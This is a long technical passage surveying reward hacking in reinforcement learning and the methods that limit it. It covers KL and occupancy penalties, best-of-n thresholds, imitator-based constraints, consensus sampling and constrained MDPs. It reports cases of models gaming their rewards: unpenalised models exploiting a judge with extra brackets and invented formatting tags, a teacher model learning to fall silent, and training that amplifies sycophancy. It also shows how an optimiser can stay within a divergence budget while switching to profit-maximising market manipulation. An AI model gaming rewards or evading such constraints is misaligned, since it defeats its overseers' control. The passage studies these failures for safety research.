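The theorem uses occupancy measures because a small change in actions can greatly change which states a policy reaches. In one of the paper's test environments, which simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

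They compared the penalties in five environments:

- In the traffic simulator, an unrestrained policy raises average speed by blocking on-ramps so that cars on the motorway move freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In the glucose simulator, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
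- In a simple grid, a robot waters tomatoes and gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered.

To penalise divergence in occupancy, the researchers trained a classifier, much as GAIL does, to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from, and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

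| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | – | 6.9 |
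| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | – | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – | 8.5 |

In the glucose task, policies trained with penalties on actions did slightly worse than the base policy, while penalties on occupancy closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less in the glucose task than in the tomato grid, where it made a large difference. In the pandemic task, the best result (−10.2) came from a KL penalty on states alone.

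These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the true reward. A developer without the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that any such penalty needs a reasonably good base policy or proxy to get near-optimal results. Otherwise, a strong penalty limits performance and a weak one allows hacking.

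The chatbot column has no separate figures for occupancy, since the two kinds of penalty are the same when an episode is one prompt and one answer. They differ once an agent uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

### Where best-of-n stops helping

For the trading assistant, the true value of best-of-n peaks at $n=7$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this point the hacking threshold and gives an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds it using answers with both proxy and true scores. Developers therefore need some trustworthy judgments, but only once, to choose $n$.

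The paper also states a theorem, too general as written, that the true reward as a function of $n$ either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, which would make the peak easy to find. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 90th and 95th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward rises from 0.250 at $n=1$ to 0.253 at $n=2$, is down to 0.212 at $n=5$, and is back up to 0.259 at $n=13$, after which it falls towards zero. There is a single peak in $n$ if the average true reward of answers with a given proxy score first rises and then falls as that score increases, as it does in the trading example.

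Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed why large $n$ makes the selected answers worse. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the base policy. The average error on the selected answers can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. For best-of-n without tied scores, this bound is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$, or 22 times the original error at $n=1{,}000$.

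No selection method can avoid such losses entirely. Suppose an ideal policy makes its own answers $C$ times as likely, on average, as the base policy does. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any feasible $C$ of at least 16, there is a problem on which the method falls short of such a policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the loss is at least 0.125 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to at least 1. Selection can therefore find good answers reliably only if they are reasonably common under the base policy.

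Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gets close to this limit by applying a chi-squared penalty during selection. It weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a threshold, so weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n became less accurate at large $n$, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off.

A method that levels off can miss better answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution varies from prompt to prompt. If many answers score close to the maximum, choosing cautiously among them loses little. If high scores are rare, the stronger exponential weights of the KL penalty are better at picking them out. (They call the first case heavy-tailed, but not in Kwa and colleagues' sense, since their rewards are bounded.) Their method uses the top scores for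 each prompt to estimate which case applies, then adjusts the weights accordingly. In tests with up to 1,024 answers, it reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline of best-of-n. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers.

Another approach lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers individually. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score before choosing one. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks.

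| Selection by | GSM8K, peak → 512 answers | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus unfamiliarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and picked the most familiar answer. Pessimism clearly helped there, but perhaps partly because the reward model was unreliable to begin with.

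### Do developers still use the KL penalty?

Developers often train reasoning models on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, originally included a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed the penalty to let their models move further from the base model, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

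Smaller projects are also divided over whether to keep the penalty. *TACLer* (2026) drops it to "unlock the full potential" of the model, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because a second copy of the model would not fit in memory. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps it to prevent over-optimisation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that without the penalty the optimal policy is degenerate, because it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers.

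Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues help to explain the split. The team trained two small models on GSM8K, scoring answers with either an exact check or a language model judge. They also tried gradient regularisation, which penalises steep slopes in the reward instead of distance from the base model. The idea is that narrow peaks in the reward are often errors. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

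| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When an exact check scored the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When a judge scored them, the larger model ended up far worse than before training unless it had a penalty. Unpenalised models had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and inventing formatting tags. The researchers didn't tune the KL penalty in these runs, so it might do better than the table shows. Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but it has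 no guarantee about hidden costs, and it could steer a model towards an error that lies in a broad, flat region of the optimisation landscape.

GRPO usually clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. This restrains each update even without a KL penalty, but it doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original over thousands of updates. The penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same limitation because it measures divergence from the policy that produced the latest batch of answers. That penalty still helps with stability. Without it, GRPO's errors grew during training when rewards were sparse.

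### Resetting the reference model

Some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this in long training runs because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate the objective and slows learning.

Ackermann and colleagues derive what this does to the ideal policy. Each stage multiplies the previous policy by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$, so after $k$ stages

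$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{k\tilde R(a)/\beta}.$$

This is the policy that a single stage with a penalty of strength $\beta/k$ would produce. If the trading firm uses $\beta=10$, manipulation becomes 2.2 times as likely after one stage, 45 times as likely after five, and 604 times as likely after ten. No stage moves the policy more than 0.06 nats from that stage's reference, but the final policy is 3.8 nats from the traders' policy. Repeated quantilization has the same problem, since three rounds with $q=0.5$ amount to one round with $q=0.125$.

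A firm could keep a fixed limit by doubling $\beta$ at each stage. The total multiplier on the reward is then $1/\beta+1/(2\beta)+1/(4\beta)+\dots$, which never exceeds $2/\beta$, so the combined penalty never falls below $\beta/2$. But each stage would also achieve less than the one before, and developers reset the reference to avoid this.

In practice, resets can improve the true reward even though they loosen the bound. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using a large reward model in place of people's real preferences. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78% for one model, and helped two of the other three. Lowering $\beta$ to match did not produce the same gain, although the ideal policies are identical under the formula. The researchers attribute the difference to long stages settling on broad, flat peaks where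 the reward model is more accurate, which gives each new stage a better starting point. On a set of general instructions, however, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty for only one of three model sizes.

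## When the trusted policy is itself a learned model

Quantilizers and KL penalties are only as safe as their base policy. A firm may trust its traders, but it can't look up the probability that they would choose a given plan in a situation they have never faced, so in practice it trains a model to imitate them and uses that as the base policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimiser can stay close to such a model while doing things that the people the model imitates would never do.

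### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The first step is a short counterexample. Suppose a trader never manipulates the market, an imitator of that trader does so with probability 0.001, and an assistant behaves exactly like the imitator. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trader}\,\|\,\text{imitator})&=-\ln 0.999\approx0.001\\
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{assistant}\,\|\,\text{imitator})&=0\\
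D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{assistant}\,\|\,\text{trader})&=\infty.
\end{aligned}$$

Training the imitator with the log loss makes the divergence from the person the firm trusts to the imitator small, and a KL penalty on the assistant makes the divergence from the assistant to the imitator small. Neither limits the divergence from the assistant to the person.

An error that the imitator makes one time in a thousand may do little harm while the assistant only copies the imitator. It becomes a problem when an optimiser searches for such errors and makes them more common.

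### What an imitator can't rule out

A careful imitator must allow for such errors in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and it loses weight when it predicts badly. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can run this method, called Solomonoff induction, exactly.

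Suppose we add the instruction "after the exchange first closes for a whole week, maximise profit" to a program that predicts the traders well. If the exchange has never closed for a week, the old and new programs made the same predictions for every recorded morning, so the records are not evidence for one over the other. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the new program has $2^{-20}$, or about a millionth, of the old one's weight.

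The same instruction can be added to every program. Together, the altered programs hold at least a millionth of the total weight, so once the exchange has closed for a week, the imitator gives any sequence of plans at least a millionth of the probability that a profit maximiser would give it. The maximiser's KL divergence from the imitator is then at most

$$\ln 2^{20}\approx13.9\text{ nats},$$

however many mornings follow. The assistant pays once to switch, and after that the imitator also expects it to go on maximising.

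Simple behaviours keep the most probability because they need the shortest instructions. "Maximise profit" is much shorter than a full account of how a particular group of people would handle a crisis. An optimiser may therefore deviate less from the trusted model by maximising than by doing something complicated but more human.

### The theorem

The general result covers any reward function and any event that happens for the first time. From then on, some policy comes as close as you like to the highest expected reward available, and its KL divergence from the imitator is limited by the combined length of four things:

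- a description of the event
- a description of the reward function
- a number that tells the search for a good policy when to stop
- a small fixed amount of code.

The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrator behaves, how long the agent runs afterwards, or how much training data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet, and these run out extremely slowly. One such event is reaching a step whose number is easy to describe. After a million steps, the next power of two is $2^{20}$, and after a trillion steps it is $2^{40}$. Writing 40 in binary takes one more digit than writing 20, so a million times as much experience makes this event only about one bit harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

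The agent can copy the imitator, which adds no KL divergence, until such an event occurs, however late that is, and then use its whole KL budget. A limit on the average divergence per step is therefore misleading, because 13.9 nats spread over a million steps is almost nothing per step.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but it does not guarantee that training will find it. This result is alarming only if a policy must behave harmfully to get nearly maximal reward, as the trading assistant must.

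A quantilizer over whole lifetimes would be harder to exploit in this way, because it limits how much more likely any outcome can become than under the trusted policy. A quantilizer that makes a new choice each morning loses this advantage.

Some other measures of distance do worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 5%, the trading assistant would maximise its reward by moving five percentage points from the cautious plan to manipulation, which would rise from 0.1% to 5.1% of mornings. This happens even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the traders.

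### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student in a conversation, and a second copy, trained further with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. A separate model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher's reward was the sum of those scores. Each conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

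The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. A weak penalty no longer constrained the teacher once it found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning at all. They therefore built a network that limited the teacher's total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation and let the teacher choose how to divide that total among tokens.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also replied with nothing, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After those, the base model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used very few nats. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the transcript and so earned more reward. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of them on the same switch but made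 it less reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

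Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the divergence allowed per token. But the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

The experiment doesn't show whether the imitator is to blame for this or just the reward. A budget of 10 nats lets a teacher adopt a behaviour that the base policy shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers fall silent in this way less often than that, which would put the trained teacher further from real teachers than from the base policy. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. If real teachers did fall silent that often, a perfect imitator would have allowed the same result. A budget of 10 nats also isn't especially strict for a short conversation, since best-of-n sampling doesn't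 reach it until $n$ is about 60,000.

The experiment supports the claim that a single early departure from the trusted policy can produce a lasting switch to simple behaviour. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple whatever the reward.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Newer work has found that related problems can arise without an unprecedented event. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model until just before its validation score began to fall, then used that version as the reference for a KL penalty. The penalty did not make further training both stable and productive. It penalises answers to which the reference assigns low probability, but barely penalises the model for no longer producing most of the reference's good answers, so the model can collapse onto a few shortcuts already present in the reference.

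*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives when KL-penalised training makes an unwanted behaviour more frequent than it was in the base model. For a strong penalty $\beta$, the change in frequency is approximately the behaviour's covariance with the reward under the base policy, divided by $\beta$. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these answers score one point higher than the rest. In the ideal KL-penalised policy, flattery rises to about 11% with $\beta=10$ and 23% with $\beta=1$. If the base model already flatters more than the people it learned from, the training amplifies that error too.

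Cohen and colleagues' description of the leading language models as tied to a purely predictive model no longer fits all of them. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty that creates this tie. Where the penalty remains, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook since updated, describes the reference as the model from the previous training stage, which need not be purely predictive. Dropping the penalty avoids reliance on an imperfect imitator, but only by removing any tie to a trusted policy.

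### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed repair keeps the KL constraint but replaces the base policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. That imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

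Suppose two models of a trader remain, the first with twice the weight of the second.

| Plan | First model | Second model | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.483 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.30 |
| Aggressive | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.197 | 0.19 |
| Manipulation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.06 |

If the first model is the true one, the Bayesian average wrongly allows some manipulation, while the pessimistic imitator allows none. If the second is true, the pessimistic imitator is too cautious, but it never gives an action more probability than the trader does.

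This is why the KL guarantee carries over. Let $\nu_\alpha$ be the pessimistic imitator and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator. As long as the true model is among those that remain, $\nu_\alpha(a)\le\pi_E(a)$ for every action, so for any policy $\pi$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\nu_\alpha(a)}\;\ge\;\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_E(a)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E).$$

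A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take an action, no policy with a finite limit on its divergence can take it either.

The true model remains throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, this bound is 99.9%. But the designers don't know $w$, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no general advice on estimating it. The true model must also be among the candidates from the start, which is the realizability assumption again.

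The optimiser must also be able to ask for help. In the table, the imitator's probabilities for the four plans add up to 0.94, so any policy that always acts is at least $-\ln0.94\approx0.06$ nats away from it. Over 1,000 such decisions, the minimum is about 62 nats. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving no reward for an episode that stops because the optimiser declines to act, so that it acts whenever its budget allows. They also suggest having a person take over when it declines.

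### How often it asks

If $\theta_t$ is the probability that the imitator asks for help at step $t$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Because the sum is finite, requests become rarer, but they need not stop. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion. The bound is also very large, at about $10^{35}$ with four actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above.

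The imitator did far better in a toy example. It learned to choose restaurant features for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the employee it was replacing. Clients left if the suggestions clearly failed to follow the pattern they wanted. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Three-eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked on about 4% of those. But the employee's true policy was among the models it started with, and there were few enough models to search.

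In the forum discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter described a much harder case, in which a different model disagrees with all the others at each decision. The imitator has to ask every time, in case that model is right, and each answer eliminates only one model. A thousand equally weighted models could then require about a thousand requests, whereas ten would be enough if each answer eliminated half of the remaining models. One of the paper's authors accepted the example but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong models would make mistakes early on.

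Another commenter sketched a way to ask for help less often, by acting alone when the models that favour an action outweigh the rest by more than the total weight of all harmful models. For a deterministic demonstrator, the number of requests then depends mainly on the ratio of the harmful models' total weight to the true model's weight. The first commenter thought this ratio could well be $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the method useless, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

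In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation is useful in similar ones. With this and standard learning assumptions, the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor and its rate of requests both approach zero, even though the agent can never start again after a mistake. Progress can be very slow if situations differ in many ways. With ten dimensions of variation, running the agent a million times as long only cuts the bound on the average loss by about half.

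### Limits of the repair

The pessimistic imitator is purely theoretical. Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to approximate it for a language model, so they could not test this fix on Mixtral. Their negative result also concerns an idealised learner, and real networks may assign more or less probability to strange behaviour. They argue that a problem in an ideal form of careful reasoning is reason to worry about systems that approach it.

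Even a perfect version would be no safer than a KL penalty measured from the real demonstrator, and a weak penalty can still make the traders' rare manipulation far more common. A strong penalty keeps the agent away from both terrible and brilliant actions that no person would take. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" from the approach, but not the best possible.

### Methods that already run

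An obvious approximation is to train several imitators and compare them. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover all the important possibilities. Imitators trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. The designers assume that at least $s$ of their $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If it rejects $R$ answers in a row, it gives no answer. The chance that it gives an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance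 for the $s$ safest models.

Suppose two trading models each manipulate on 0.1% of mornings and otherwise agree, while a third always manipulates. Picking a model at random each morning would lead to manipulation on about a third of mornings. With $s=2$ and $R=4$, consensus sampling manipulates on about 0.19% of mornings and declines to choose on about 6%.

Kalai and colleagues ran a small test with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling returned none of the tampered images for 30 prompts. It abstained 37% of the time with $R=1$ and never with $R=4$. The test was easy because the tampering source gave all its probability to its own images, and 30 prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12%.

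Long texts are harder because even safe language models may rarely agree on one. If two models share 90% of their probability at each token, their overlap over 100 tokens can be as low as 0.003%, so the algorithm would almost never answer. Short answers, such as yes or no, avoid this problem. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), uses the record of rejected answers to identify models that seem unsafe for a task and exclude them from the group.

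*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward model instead of the base policy. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model beat human answers much more often with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. This reduces the need for a trustworthy imitator, but the reward model alone then has to give low scores to harmful answers, including those whose harm no human judge noticed.

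## Constrained Markov decision processes

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep an agent close to a trusted policy, which is often hard to find. Constrained reinforcement learning doesn't need one, but the designers have to specify a separate cost function for each harm they want to limit.

### Reward, cost and budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more such costs. If $C(s,a)$ is the written cost and $d$ is the budget for an episode, the problem is

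$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,C)\le d.$$

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) credit the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and describe limits on expected total cost as among the most popular constraints in the field.

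Suppose the trading firm knows that manipulation is a problem. It writes down a cost of 1 for manipulation and 0 for every other plan, so the expected cost is the share of mornings on which the assistant manipulates the market.

| Budget $d$ | Mornings with manipulation | Average profit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 4.006 | 3.91 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4.06 | 3.06 |
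| 0.05 | 5% | 4.3 | −0.7 |
| 1 or more | all | 10 | −90 |

With a budget of 0, the assistant takes the aggressive plan every morning. This policy has a true value of 4, higher than any quantilizer's, because the firm has told the assistant which profitable plan is bad. A quantilizer doesn't have that information, so it manipulates with some probability at every $q$. With a budget of 0.005, the constrained assistant has the same policy as the 0.2-quantilizer, with a true value of 3.53.

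If the budget is above 0, the assistant uses all of it, because each morning of manipulation earns 6 more than the aggressive plan, although its true value is 94 lower. If the firm's written cost omits manipulation, the assistant behaves like the plain maximiser whatever the budget, and its true value is −90.

### The linear program

With only four plans, the answer is easy to see. For longer tasks, the problem becomes a linear program over occupancy measures, as Kosoy's version of the quantilizer did. In the discounted setting, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with a visit at step $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the program is

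$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu\ge0}\quad&\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\tilde R(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'\\
&\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,C(s,a)\le d.
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line consists of flow equations. The agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another state, so the visits on the left must equal the starts and arrivals on the right. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, turn a solution back into a policy as in Kosoy's version. In each state, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\mu(s,a)$.

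If the designers know the transition rule and the problem is small enough, a standard linear programming solver can find the best policy. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the linear program has 10,000 unknowns and 1,001 constraints, which is routine. But a program for a chat model would need unknowns for every possible text, so developers have to train a policy from experience instead.

The linear program also shows that the best policy may have to randomise. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. But with a budget of 0.01, the trading assistant earns the most profit by manipulating on 1% of mornings, which it can't do with a fixed action in each state.

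With few budgets, the agent needs to randomise in only a few states. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints. With 1,000 states and one budget, there are 1,001 constraints, so at most 1,001 values of $\mu(s,a)$ need to be positive. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive value, so the agent has to randomise between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, an agent with $K$ budgets never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states.

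Designers may prefer a policy that doesn't randomise. In the trading example, the best fixed plan within a budget of 0.01 is the aggressive one. It earns 0.06 less profit than the best random policy but is worth 0.94 more, because any fixed plan that manipulates would exceed the budget. Finding the best fixed policy is harder in longer tasks, since the problem is no longer a linear program, but McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the best as the designer likes.

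### The multiplier as a price

Instead of forbidding the agent to exceed its budget, designers can charge it for cost. The Lagrangian subtracts a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of cost above the budget and adds the same amount for each unit below it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\,\big(J(\pi,C)-d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* that the agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward $\tilde R-\lambda C$, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

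Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves at price $\lambda$. It is never lower than the best return within the budget, because a policy within the budget pays no net charge. Every price therefore gives an upper limit on what the agent can earn, and the lowest of these limits is the most informative. For the trading assistant with a budget of 0.01,

$$g(\lambda)=\max(4,\;10-\lambda)+0.01\lambda.$$

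| Price $\lambda$ | Best plan at that price | Upper limit $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manipulation | 10 |
| 3 | Manipulation | 7.03 |
| 6 | Aggressive and manipulation tie | 4.06 |
| 10 | Aggressive | 4.10 |

The limit is lowest at a price of 6, where it equals the 4.06 that the best policy earns. The price is also the rate at which profit rises with the budget, so if the firm raises the budget by 0.01, profit rises by $6\times0.01=0.06$. If the budget is so large that the agent wouldn't use it all, the price is 0.

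### Why there is no duality gap

In many optimisation problems, even the lowest upper limit is above the best achievable value, and the difference is called the duality gap. The trading example has a gap if the assistant must stick to one plan instead of randomising. Its best profit within a budget of 0.01 is then 4, but the lowest upper limit is still 4.06.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds in general. Let $P(d)$ be the best return with budget $d$. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets, the result satisfies the flow equations, so some policy produces it. That policy's return and cost are the averages of the original two policies' returns and costs. $P$ is therefore concave, meaning its graph never falls below the line segment between two of its points.

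A concave curve has a tangent line at $d$ that never falls below the curve. If its slope is $\lambda$, every policy satisfies

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)\;\le\;P\big(J(\pi,C)\big)\;\le\;P(d)+\lambda\,\big(J(\pi,C)-d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda)\le P(d)$. With this $\lambda$, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds the best return within the budget, so the duality gap is zero. For the trading assistant, $P(d)=4+6d$ for budgets up to 1, so the slope is 6.

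The proof works only because it averages occupancy measures rather than action probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it chooses "go" at both of two steps, and the episode ends if it chooses "stop". Always going earns 1 and always stopping earns 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that goes with probability 0.5 at each step and earns 0.25 on average. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that goes with probability 0.5 at the first step and always goes at the second if it gets there, so it earns 0.5 on average.

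The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that at least one policy stay strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). Altman had earlier proved that there is no duality gap for countable sets of states, and Paternain and colleagues extend this to continuous states and actions. They also show that restricting the policy to a neural network adds only a small gap if the network can approximate every policy closely.

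Slater's condition keeps the price finite. If some policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the budget, then, as *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) shows in a more general setting,

$$\lambda\;\le\;\frac{P(d)-J(\bar\pi,\tilde R)}{d-J(\bar\pi,C)}.$$

With a budget of 0.01, always taking the aggressive plan gives a bound of $0.06/0.01=6$, which is exactly the right price.

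A budget of 0 never meets Slater's condition, because a nonnegative cost can't average less than 0. This doesn't matter in the trading example, where any multiplier of 6 or more stops manipulation, and in general a finite linear program has no duality gap as long as some policy stays within the budget. With continuous actions, however, there may be no finite multiplier that enforces the ban. Suppose an agent chooses an amount $x$ between 0 and 1, with reward $\sqrt x$ and cost $x$. If the multiplier is $\lambda\ge0.5$, it chooses $x=1/(4\lambda^2)$, which is small when $\lambda$ is large but never 0.

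### When the right price isn't enough

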